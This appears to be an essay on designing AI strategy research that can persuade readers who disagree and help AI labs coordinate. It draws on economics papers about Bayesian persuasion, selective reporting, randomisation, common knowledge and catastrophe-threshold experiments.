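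This is the best evidence here that demonstrations can bring people closer together, and it supports what the sceptics say about themselves. But nearly half of the forecasters did not change their estimates at all after a result that most of them had failed to predict. The result also made people less worried, which is the opposite of what a sponsor hoping to raise the alarm would have wanted. If the risk from those models really was low, that sponsor would have been wrong to regret the outcome. Newer models might produce a different result. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%.

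People can agree on what to do about a risk without agreeing on its size. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as for a 25% chance. If a safety rule is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.1%, the median sceptic and the median concerned participant should both support it already, and further evidence for the risk has no persuasion value. If the rule is worth adopting only above 5%, a demonstration that moved a sceptic from 1% to 3.37% would not win their support.

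## Research designed to learn and research designed to convince

A sponsor decides what to test, how to test it and what to publish, and the choices that would teach the sponsor most may convince nobody else. *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, 2016) illustrates this with a school superintendent who is considering vouchers for private schools. She has always thought that test scores depend on whether a child's home is poor or privileged, but she has begun to wonder whether only the school matters. A private school will take one child of her choice, and she can follow a second child at a public school.

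To find out for herself, she should send a poor child to the private school and follow a privileged child at the public one. The privileged child will score higher if background matters more, and the poor child will score higher if schooling does. Drawing lots would only risk spoiling the test, because if the privileged child won the private place, both theories would predict that this child would score higher.

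Now suppose a colleague also has to agree. The colleague thinks that a private school does nothing for a poor child but a public school holds a privileged child back. If the poor child scores higher, the superintendent will credit the private school and the colleague will blame the public one, so the superintendent's ideal test doesn't settle their disagreement.

*Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) recommends that experiments meant to inform a policy choice concentrate on the policies most likely to raise welfare. This is sensible advice for a funder choosing its own grants, but a funder who wants to persuade a critic may also have to test the critic's favourite policy, even if the funder has already ruled it out.

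### Two ways to judge a report

Even once the data are in, the best report depends on what readers are free to do with it. Andrews and Shapiro (2022), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, compare two standards. Let θ be the truth, X the data and c(X) the analyst's report. Let L(d, θ) be the loss from making decision *d* when the truth is θ, and let Eₐ be an average taken by the beliefs of reader *a*. Then

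Decision risk = Eₐ[ L(c(X), θ) ]

Communication risk = Eₐ[ min_d Eₐ[ L(d, θ) | c(X) ] ]

Decision risk is what a reader expects to lose if they have to do what the report recommends. Communication risk is what they expect to lose if they use the report to update their beliefs and then make their own decision. In both cases the analyst is honest and wants every reader to do well.

Their main example is a trial of deworming drugs whose results governments will use to decide how much to subsidise them. Everyone accepts that deworming cannot reduce a child's weight. But the sample is small, so the treated children may, by chance, gain less than the others. In one real trial, the treated children gained 0.9 kg on average and those on a placebo gained 1.0 kg, an estimated effect of −0.1 kg.

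If governments had to set the subsidy equal to the reported estimate, the analyst should report zero instead of −0.1. The effect can't be negative, so zero is closer to the truth than any negative number, and reporting it lowers decision risk for every government. If governments make up their own minds, the analyst should report −0.1. A government that knows the effect can't be negative will not tax the drugs, and how far the estimate falls below zero is useful evidence. Suppose the government thinks the true gain is either 0 or 0.4 kg, with equal credence, and that the estimate has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 kg. An estimate of −0.1 lowers its credence in the larger gain to 21% and an estimate of −0.5 lowers it to 4%, a difference the government would miss if the analyst reported both as zero.

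Scientists seem to write for readers who decide for themselves. Of 20 deworming studies in a review, four had negative estimates, and none of the four replaced its estimate with zero. Andrews and Shapiro prove that discarding information never lowers communication risk. Publishing the average for each group, 0.9 and 1.0, is better than publishing only the difference between them.

The conflict is sharper when a trial compares several drugs and all do equally well. An analyst who must choose for everyone should pick one at random, since choosing no drug is worse than choosing any of them. An analyst who informs doctors should report the tie, because a doctor with another reason to prefer one drug can then act on it. For every reporting rule in this example, another does at least as well for all readers, and better for some, by at least one of these two standards. UpToDate, a publisher of clinical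 advice, reported the tie when it found no clear difference in efficacy among a common class of antidepressants, and it recommended choosing on other grounds, such as the patient's preference.

The standards do not differ when all readers share the same beliefs and goals. The analyst can then recommend the decision that readers would all make if they saw the full data, and they lose nothing by following it. Even when readers have different beliefs or goals, a recommendation may be the right product if a committee will make one decision for everybody, such as which drug a health service will pay for.

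Publishing only a recommendation can lose a study's persuasion value, as the earlier example of the funders shows. The sponsor starts at a credence of 0.9, so it would back the proposal after either finding from the study that is right 80% of the time. Its recommendation would therefore always be "back it", and the large funder would learn nothing, stay at 0.3 and decline. If the sponsor publishes the finding, it gains a persuasion value of 70, and the large funder gains 10 by its own beliefs.

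### When to randomise

Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, turn the superintendent's problem into a general theory. Their experimenter chooses a design and a rule for acting on the results so as to maximise

λ × (expected payoff by the experimenter's beliefs) + (1 − λ) × (lowest expected payoff by the beliefs of anyone in the audience)

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. An experimenter with a λ of 1 cares only about their own beliefs and never needs to randomise. If one way of assigning people to treatment looks most informative, randomising can only produce that assignment or a worse one. An experimenter with a λ slightly below 1 usually doesn't need to randomise either.

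An experimenter who gives any weight to convincing an audience should randomise once the sample is large enough. Any fixed assignment leaves some people untested with the treatment and others untested without it, and a sceptic can believe that those missing cases are the ones that matter. If the decision is based on a standard randomised trial of N people, the share of people for whom the policy succeeds is at most 1/√N below what the ideal decision would achieve, whatever the reader believes.

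In one constructed example, a fixed assignment has a loss of at least (1 − λ)/8, so randomising must be better whenever N is above 64/(1 − λ)². That threshold is 256 people if the experimenter gives the audience the same weight as themselves, and 6,400 if the audience's weight is only 0.1. These bounds are cautious, so randomising may be better even with fewer people. The theory fits practice fairly well. Drug companies randomise because they have to satisfy regulators, while a firm trying out an expensive new process at a handful of sites picks the sites where it expects to learn most.

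Another economist, Kasy, reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that critics form their beliefs after they see the group assignments. If critics can always find fault with the assignments afterwards, the experimenter gains nothing by randomizing. Banerjee and colleagues reply that journal referees usually forgive an unlucky random assignment. A sponsor whose critics are less forgiving should get them to agree to the design before assigning the groups.

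AI strategy researchers can seldom randomise. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and nobody can randomly assign governments to sign a treaty. With so few cases, a researcher learns most by choosing them deliberately, as the superintendent did, but sceptics will find plenty to object to in that choice.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Deliberately choosing evidence can also serve a sponsor at the reader's expense, even if the reader knows exactly what the sponsor is doing. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses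 to call, but must report the result honestly.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. It points to guilt with probability

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, because half of that group is guilty and a 50% chance of guilt is just enough for her to convict. She does so even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

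The judge reasons correctly. Her credence is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, so it still averages 0.3. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 70% of cases correctly, the same share as if she had acquitted everyone.

The large funder is in the judge's position, with a credence of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the sponsor could slant a study in the same way, so that its result always favoured a helpful proposal and favoured a harmful one three times out of seven.

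| Study | Chance of a grant, by the large funder's beliefs | Value to the large funder | Value to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.38 | 10 | 70 |
| Slanted like the prosecutor's | 0.60 | 0 | 86 |
| Always right | 0.30 | 30 | 90 |

Unlike the prosecutor, this sponsor wants the grant only if the proposal helps. The sponsor still prefers the slanted study to the one that is right 80% of the time, because with a credence of 0.9 that the proposal will help, they worry more about missing a good proposal than about passing a bad one. Both funders would prefer perfect evidence, but it is rarely available in AI strategy. A sincere sponsor can therefore be tempted to slant a study because they are confident.

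Slanting a study is fragile, though, because a favourable result brings the reader only just to the threshold. If the large funder's credence were 0.29 instead of 0.30, a favourable result would raise it only to 0.49, and the funder would decline. The prosecutor therefore needs to know the judge's starting point. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines what happens when the prosecutor knows only how often the court convicts. A sponsor writing for readers with different credences cannot bring them all exactly to the threshold at once.

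The prosecutor also needs the judge to trust that the reported result is the real one. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic where the law requires disclosure or where researchers must register a trial before they enrol anyone. They also consider a lobbyist who commissions a study for a well-meaning politician. In their simple version, the lobbyist should pay for a fully revealing study if the lobbyist's interests are close enough to the public's, and for no study otherwise, so a slanted study is never the best choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if industries do profit from slanted research, it may be because the audience is not fully rational or because the sponsor can distort the results afterwards.

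### Picking the sample and hiding the failures

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies researchers who can use private information to influence a trial. In the model, a treatment is equally likely to work or fail in each of two cities. The researcher wants approval and tests one person in one city, and that person scores 0, 1 or 2. The treatment adds a point if it works, and luck may add another.

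If the researcher picks the city at random, a score of 2 proves that the treatment works there. The treatment still has a 50% chance of working in the other city, so the evaluator's estimate of the average effect is 0.75. Suppose instead that the researcher secretly knows whether the treatment works in one city, tests it there if it does, and goes to the other city if it doesn't. The chance of a score of 2 rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but an evaluator who expects this behaviour lowers the estimate after that score to 0.67. If approval requires an estimate of 0.7, a researcher who picks at random gets it a quarter of the time. A researcher who is expected to select the city never gets it, which leaves both the researcher and the evaluator worse off. The researcher would like to promise to choose at random, but would gain by breaking the promise if the evaluator believed it.

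Selection sometimes helps the evaluator. Someone inclined to approve the treatment can learn more from a score of 0 in a hand-picked city, because it implies that the treatment fails in both cities. Choosing which people receive the treatment can even help a demanding evaluator in this model, because it makes a real effect easier to distinguish from luck. These benefits depend on the evaluator knowing how the researcher selects.

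Di Tillio and colleagues cite evidence of selection in practice. Among 111 American trials of an energy-saving programme, the early ones tended to take place where the programme worked better than it did at later sites. Medical trials reported effects about 40% larger when they did not properly hide from researchers which treatment the next patient would get. Some researchers had held sealed envelopes up to the light to see the assignment. An AI strategy researcher could make a similar selection by judging voluntary safety commitments only by the companies that kept them.

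A sponsor can report selectively without special knowledge before the study. Suppose the sponsor can run several independent studies, each right 80% of the time, and, if any are favourable, publish only one of those. Suppose also that the large funder knows about this practice.

| What the sponsor publishes | Large funder's credence after the most favourable report | Value to the large funder | Value to the sponsor |
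|---|---|---|---|
| The only study | 0.63 | 10 | 70 |
| The better of two | 0.53 | 3.6 | 82.8 |
| The best of three | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of two | 0.87 | 16.4 | 57.2 |

Hiding an unfavourable study benefits the sponsor when there are two studies, but when there are three, the funder ignores the report. If the funder mistook the best of three studies for the only one, it would make the grant, with an expected loss of 4.4 under its original beliefs. Disclosure requires some discipline because, as the last row shows, publishing both studies is best for the large funder but leaves the sponsor 12.8 worse off than publishing only one. One favourable and one unfavourable finding cancel out, leaving the funder's belief at 0.3.

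### A minimum benefit for the reader

A reader who cannot control how sponsors design studies could still refuse to consider studies that benefit only the sponsor. *Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) proposes such a rule for drug trials. The regulator sets a minimum expected social benefit for a trial, taking into account the effects of the decision that will follow. A company may then run any trial that meets the minimum. The regulator doesn't need to know the company's costs or profits, which the company has reasons to misstate.

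Without the rule, a company that could stop a trial at any time would stop as soon as the estimated effect became barely positive, which is the prosecutor's strategy. Under the rule, it must wait for stronger evidence, at least early on. In a simulation based on past clinical trials, Adusumilli and Vemulapati set the minimum at the benefit expected from a conventional trial of 300 patients. The company could meet that minimum with 48% fewer patients on average, saving nearly $6 million. Some slant remains, because after about 530 patients the company may again stop as soon as the estimate reaches zero.

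The large funder could adopt a similar rule and read only studies that are worth at least 10 by its own beliefs. The single study and the published pair would qualify, but the slanted study and the better of two studies would not.

Applying the rule to AI strategy would be difficult. The proposal assumes that the company and the regulator start with the same beliefs, which they can estimate from thousands of earlier trials. Adusumilli and Vemulapati acknowledge that this assumption suits follow-up treatments better than new kinds of drug, and advanced AI has even fewer precedents. They also expect the company and the regulator to agree after sharing their information, but the forecasters who spent weeks debating AI risk did not reach agreement. The funder can still use its own credence to judge a proposed study, as long as the sponsor describes the design before running the study.

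### Writing a strategy report for readers who disagree

A sponsor should publish the evidence in a form that readers can combine with their own beliefs. For the study that is right 80% of the time, the sponsor need only report that a favourable finding is four times as likely if the proposal helps as if it harms. Any reader can then multiply their own odds by four. The large funder's odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a credence of 0.63. The sponsor could also state the conclusion for several priors, for instance by saying that a favourable finding justifies backing the proposal for anyone who started above 0.2. A reader who started at 0.1 would then see that the sponsor had considered their view.

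Most strategy reports rest on arguments whose accuracy is unknown, so readers have to judge them by their reasoning. A reader who rejects one step of an argument for an AI treaty may accept the others and reach a weaker conclusion. If the sponsor publishes only the recommendation, that reader has to accept or reject it whole. Unfavourable results matter, like the negative estimates for deworming, because readers cannot correct for evidence that the sponsor has left out.

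Publishing more detail helps only readers who can use it, and few ministers will read a long appendix. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who can take in only part of the results may reasonably worry about who chose that part. This worry, they suggest, is a possible justification for pre-analysis plans, in which researchers list, before seeing the data, the outcomes they will report. A strategy group could likewise decide in advance which questions its summary will answer, and then answer them whatever it finds.

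Registered research plans can be too rigid. In an Indonesian experiment that Banerjee and colleagues describe, communities ranked their households from poor to rich, and the rankings became less accurate as the meetings went on. The researchers could have added breaks, but they felt bound by the design they had registered. It would have been better to add the breaks and register the change. AI systems can change a lot during a year-long study, so a strategy group will probably need to revise its plans and should keep a public record of the revisions.

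Many conclusions about AI also extrapolate from past technologies to systems that do not yet exist. Banerjee and colleagues argue that applying results to new settings is always subjective. They think researchers should label such claims as speculation and state them as precise predictions that later data could refute. Researchers studying a new disclosure rule, for example, might predict how many AI companies will publish their test results within a year. Critics could then check the prediction even if they rejected the argument behind it.

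Letting critics choose the test is an old idea. The seventeenth-century physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged doctors who practised bloodletting to a contest with 300 florins at stake. They would divide 200 or 500 sick people by lot, each side would treat half, and they would compare the number of funerals. Di Tillio and colleagues interpret the lots as a fair way to settle a dispute, because both sides wanted the healthier patients. There is no record that the contest took place.

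A critic with a free choice might pick a test too weak to show anything. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that researchers compromise with partners who dislike randomisation by generating up to 100 random assignments and letting the partner choose one for any reason. A strategy group could similarly list several past agreements that would all be fair tests of its theory and let a critic choose which to study. Both sides should also agree beforehand on what each result would mean. They may find this easier than expected, because each side tends to think the evidence will prove it right.

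### Whether aiming to persuade corrupts research

One objection to research designed to convince is that researchers will slant the evidence, and that readers who suspect this will stop listening. A common reply is that a study persuades without misleading if it could have produced the opposite result.

The prosecutor's case shows that the reply is correct but sets too low a standard. His investigation clears the defendant 40% of the time, and the judge knows how it works, so it does not mislead her. Yet half the people she convicts are innocent. An investigation is useful to her only if an innocent defendant would probably pass it. The prosecutor's investigation wrongly points to guilt for 43% of innocent defendants, whereas the study that is right 80% of the time would wrongly favour only 20% of harmful proposals.

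A sceptical audience can also improve research, which the objection leaves out. The superintendent could skip randomisation until she had to convince a colleague, and many features of the modern clinical trial developed as defences against biased researchers. In Britain's 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, sealed envelopes kept the doctors who selected patients from knowing who would get the drug. A sponsor who has to convince informed opponents has much more reason to adopt similar safeguards than one writing for admirers or for people who cannot check the work.

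Distrust especially weakens a study's influence on the readers its sponsor most wants to reach. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a report that may be either official or dictated by its sponsor, and readers cannot tell which. With the study that is right 80% of the time, the large funder, whose starting probability is 0.3, will ignore a favourable finding if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the sponsor dictated it. A funder who started at 0.45 would still act on the finding unless it put that chance above 71%.

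A sponsor who expects to publish again has a selfish reason to be honest. Publishing the better of two studies, rather than doing only one and publishing it, gains the sponsor 12.8. If the large funder finds out and ignores the next report, the sponsor loses 70. Even with only one more report to come, the sponsor should expect a net loss if the chance of discovery is above about 18%. This incentive is weakest when a sponsor has one chance to influence a minister who will soon leave office. In that case, the minister should ask for a public record, made before the work began, of what the sponsor planned to study and publish.

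## Shared beliefs as a condition of joint action

An honest report that convinces its readers can still change nothing if each reader's best choice depends on what the others do. A lab might agree that a safeguard is worth having but decline to adopt it while its rivals go without. Such a lab needs evidence about AI as well as knowledge of what its rivals believe and how they will act.

### Two labs and a safeguard

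Two labs are each deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard. If the risk is real, a lab's payoffs are:

| | Other lab adopts | Other lab does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab adopts** | 4 | 0 |
| **This lab does not adopt** | 3 | 3 |

An unconvinced lab never adopts. A convinced lab that believes the other will adopt with probability *p* expects a payoff of 4*p* if it adopts and 3 if it doesn't, so it adopts only when *p* is at least 0.75.

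Suppose a sponsor sends each lab a private memo, and each memo independently has a 70% chance of convincing its lab. Even if each lab knows about the other's memo, a convinced lab can be at most 70% sure that the other is convinced too. Adopting is then worth at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the lab declines. The memos have a 49% chance of convincing both labs, and even then neither adopts.

Suppose the sponsor instead publishes a report that has a 70% chance of convincing both labs and otherwise convinces neither. A convinced lab knows that the other is convinced. If each also expects the other to adopt, both adopt, and each gets 4 instead of 3. The labs' combined gain is 2, so the report is worth up to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to a sponsor who wants them to do well. All of this is coordination value, because the same evidence produced no gain when the labs received it privately.

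More convincing memos narrow the difference but do not remove it until they are certain to work:

| Chance of convincing | Most that two private memos can achieve | Most that a public report can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

At 80%, a convinced lab is just confident enough to adopt. But the memos have a 32% chance of convincing only one lab, which then adopts alone and loses 3. These losses cancel most of the gains.

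The 1.4 is an upper limit because two convinced labs may still not adopt. If each expects the other to hold back, holding back is the right choice for both, since it guarantees 3. A lab that has no idea what the other will do sets *p* at 0.5 and expects only 2 from adopting. The labs learn from the report that they agree about the risk, but they also need a reason to expect each other to act, such as a joint announcement with a starting date. If the sponsor thinks there is a 40% chance that both convinced labs will adopt, and that otherwise neither will, the report is worth 40% of 1.4, or 0.56.

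The example also assumes that the report convinces both labs or neither. Real labs can read the same report differently, as the forecasters who debated AI risk did. A convinced lab would then adopt only if it thought the other was at least 75% likely to reach the same conclusion.

### When shared belief is not enough

Shared belief can help the two labs because each does best by adopting if the other adopts, which makes this a coordination game. The game changes if a lab that does not adopt gets 5 when the other does, perhaps because it takes customers from its slower rival. Each lab then does better by not adopting, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 4 and 3 is more than 0. Both would still prefer adopting together, for 4 each, to neither adopting, for 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a public report that convinces both labs of the risk will not get either to adopt.

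A penalty can turn the dilemma back into a coordination game. With a fine of 2, a lab that doesn't adopt gets 3 if the other adopts and 1 if neither does. A convinced lab will then adopt if it is at least 50% sure the other will. Research on how to detect and punish holdouts may therefore be worth more to convinced labs than further evidence of the risk.

Models of AI development assume different games between the companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe move earns more than the safe one in every round. Two players who always play safe expect 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p), where *p* is each player's risk of losing everything they have built up over the race. When *p* is above about 13%, both would be better off if both played safe. Learning that the risk is that high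 gives them a reason to want an agreement, but the unsafe move still earns more in each round.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. In the main scenario, the labs race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan assumes many of the numbers rather than estimating them, but the model shows how labs that fully understand a danger could still race.

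Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, keeping pace with safety is stable and racing is not. In between, both outcomes are stable, so what each firm expects of the other can determine which one occurs.

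Firms that keep pace with safety grow their profits more slowly. Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 2% a year if both did this and by 4% if both raced. Pacing together is then better for both if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 2% a year. Evidence that the risk is 3% rather than 1% could therefore make restraint possible.

Restraint also depends on what firms know about their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

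Events in September 2026 suggest how much public agreement can achieve. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period. Each lab then knew what the others had said, and knew that the others knew this too. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as remaining obstacles. On 29 September, five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (described by Gan). It commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

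This is consistent with the labs facing a prisoner's dilemma over speed. But some of the leaders may not have meant what they said, and 17 days is a short time to negotiate a speed limit.

### The electronic mail game

The list of who knows what in common knowledge is endless, and even a long part of it may work much less well than the whole. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a game about electronic mail. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, tell the same story about two generals planning an attack, and it also applies to the two labs.

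Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is real, and only lab A can find out. If it is real, A's computer automatically emails lab B. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

- If B receives nothing, then either there is no risk (a 10% chance) or there is a risk and the first email got lost (0.9%). B is about 92% sure that there is no risk, so it does not adopt.
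- If A sends the first email and hears nothing back, either the email got lost (1%) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99%). A is therefore slightly less than 50% sure that B received it. A needs to be 75% sure that B will adopt, so it does not adopt either.
- If B receives the first email but no reply to its confirmation, B is in the same position. Its confirmation probably got lost, in which case A will not adopt, so B does not adopt.

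The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. When the risk is real, the computers send an average of 100 messages. Both labs then usually know that the risk is real, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still do not adopt.

Sending a single email with no confirmations works much better. Lab A is 99% sure the email will arrive, well above 75%, so A can adopt as soon as it learns of the risk. If B receives the email, B can adopt because it expects A to. When the risk is real, both labs adopt 99% of the time. The confirmations did harm because each one gave a lab a new reason to wonder whether the other would act.

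Morris and Shin explain the difference with a weaker form of common knowledge. A fact is common *p*-belief if each person's credence in it is at least *p*, each person's credence that all of them are this confident is also at least *p*, and so on. If acting together gains each party 1 and acting alone loses *M*, each needs to believe with probability at least M / (M + 1) that the other will act. For the two labs, *M* is 3, which gives the 75% rule. The single email creates common 99%-belief when it arrives, while the chain of confirmations never creates even common 50%-belief.

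A sponsor should therefore prefer one event that every lab is confident the others noticed, such as a joint briefing, to a series of private assurances. The briefing could contain the same evidence as a set of private memos, but it also lets each person in the room see who else is there.

Morris and Shin warn that common *p*-belief may not be enough for coordination when people choose from a continuous scale. For example, two friends want to meet at one end of a street in dry weather and at the other end in wet weather, but can go to any point along it. One sees the weather, and the other has a very slightly unreliable forecast. Each moves a little towards where the other might be, and the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Similarly, labs might find it hard to slow down in proportion to a danger that each measures slightly differently. A yes-or-no safeguard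 would be easier to coordinate on.

### How people respond to public information

Experiments suggest that people treat public information differently from private information. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) describes four experiments, with 1,033 people in total, in which participants could work safely alone or try for a larger payoff that required a partner (Pacific Standard, *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*). They learned the payoffs privately, through a messenger who also informed the partner, or from a loudspeaker that both could hear. About 10% tried to coordinate when they had private knowledge, just under half when they knew something about what the partner knew, and about 90% when the knowledge was common (Association for Psychological Science, *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*).

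People seem to recognize common knowledge without working through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos of events such as a coffee spill that two security guards both saw. They then asked whether it was justified to attribute to the guards an 18-layer belief about each other's beliefs. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants said yes. When each had watched from hiding, 17.5% still said yes, although neither guard knew that the other had seen anything. Managers at a lab who make the same mistake might adopt a safeguard because they wrongly believe that rival labs share their worries.

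### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

Some dangers create a coordination game by themselves. If everyone knows that disaster will strike unless the group makes a certain total effort, each member's contribution may decide the outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. (Scott Barrett is an economist, not the Barrett who compared asteroids with nuclear war.)

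The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

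When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, each player ended up with €32.50 if everyone in the group bought 15 chips, and with €16 if no one bought any. No player could gain by dropping out of a group that exactly reached the threshold, because the group would then fall short and that player would lose €15.

In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. A group could still be safe by buying 200, which would leave each player with €30. But the game was now a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Its buyer paid €1 and got back €0.05 directly and €0.15 in reduced risk, while the ten players together gained €2.

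| Condition | Groups that avoided disaster | Average group proposal | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| Threshold known, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| Threshold uncertain, loss known | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Threshold and loss both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

With only ten groups per condition, small differences mean little, but the difference between 18 successes out of 20 and none out of 20 is hard to attribute to chance. Uncertainty about the damage had no significant effect. The average loss was still €15, and players knew exactly how many chips they needed.

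Pledges were also much more reliable in the game with a known threshold, where 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In the game with an uncertain threshold, players proposed more but bought half as much, and only about a fifth kept their pledges. This suggests that public pledges can help two labs in a coordination game settle on adopting but will help labs in a prisoner's dilemma much less.

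### How precise the threshold must be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty cooperation could survive. Let *X* be the loss from disaster, *c* the cost of an expensive chip and *b* the direct benefit of a chip to its buyer. If a group is buying just enough to be safe, buying one chip fewer saves a player c − b. It also raises the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of the threshold's range. Cooperation is therefore stable only if

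width of the range ≤ X / (c − b) = 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

They compared five conditions, again with ten groups of ten in each:

| Possible thresholds | Expected cost to a player of buying one chip fewer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
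| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, but every group in the next two rows failed. The results in the first and last rows are identical to those from 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups and the later one is not a full replication. The sharp drop in success between the second and third rows is a new result, and it occurs where the formula predicts.

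Research to locate a threshold may therefore have no coordination value for a sponsor until it is precise enough. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would have left the players in a prisoner's dilemma, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 would have changed the game they were playing.

In these experiments, players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was and chose only once. Real negotiators may act for years before better evidence arrives. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this situation with 240 people in groups of six at the University of Western Australia. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, players lost 90% of what they had left.

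One set of groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the groups that knew only the range unexpectedly received an early warning that narrowed it.

| Condition (ten groups each) | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known to be $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
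| Warning in round six: $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Warning in round six: $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the vague one made no significant difference. The chance of avoiding disaster rose from 42% to 61%, but this increase was not statistically significant, so the evidence that precise warnings prevent disasters is weaker than the evidence that they raise contributions. Most groups with the precise warning stopped around $120, which left them with about a 50% chance of disaster. Another $2 per player would have made them safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

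Uncertainty did less harm here than in the German experiments. Players could watch one another contribute over ten rounds, which may have helped, but the two games also differed in several other ways. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold, so a vague threshold may be better than none even if it is not enough to prevent disaster.

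### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to give governments a shared body of evidence about AI. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. The British government commissioned the second edition, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

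More than 100 experts contributed. The advisory panel includes nominees of 29 nations, including China, and of the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Reviewers came from civil society and from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers had full control of the content, and the panel gave only technical feedback.

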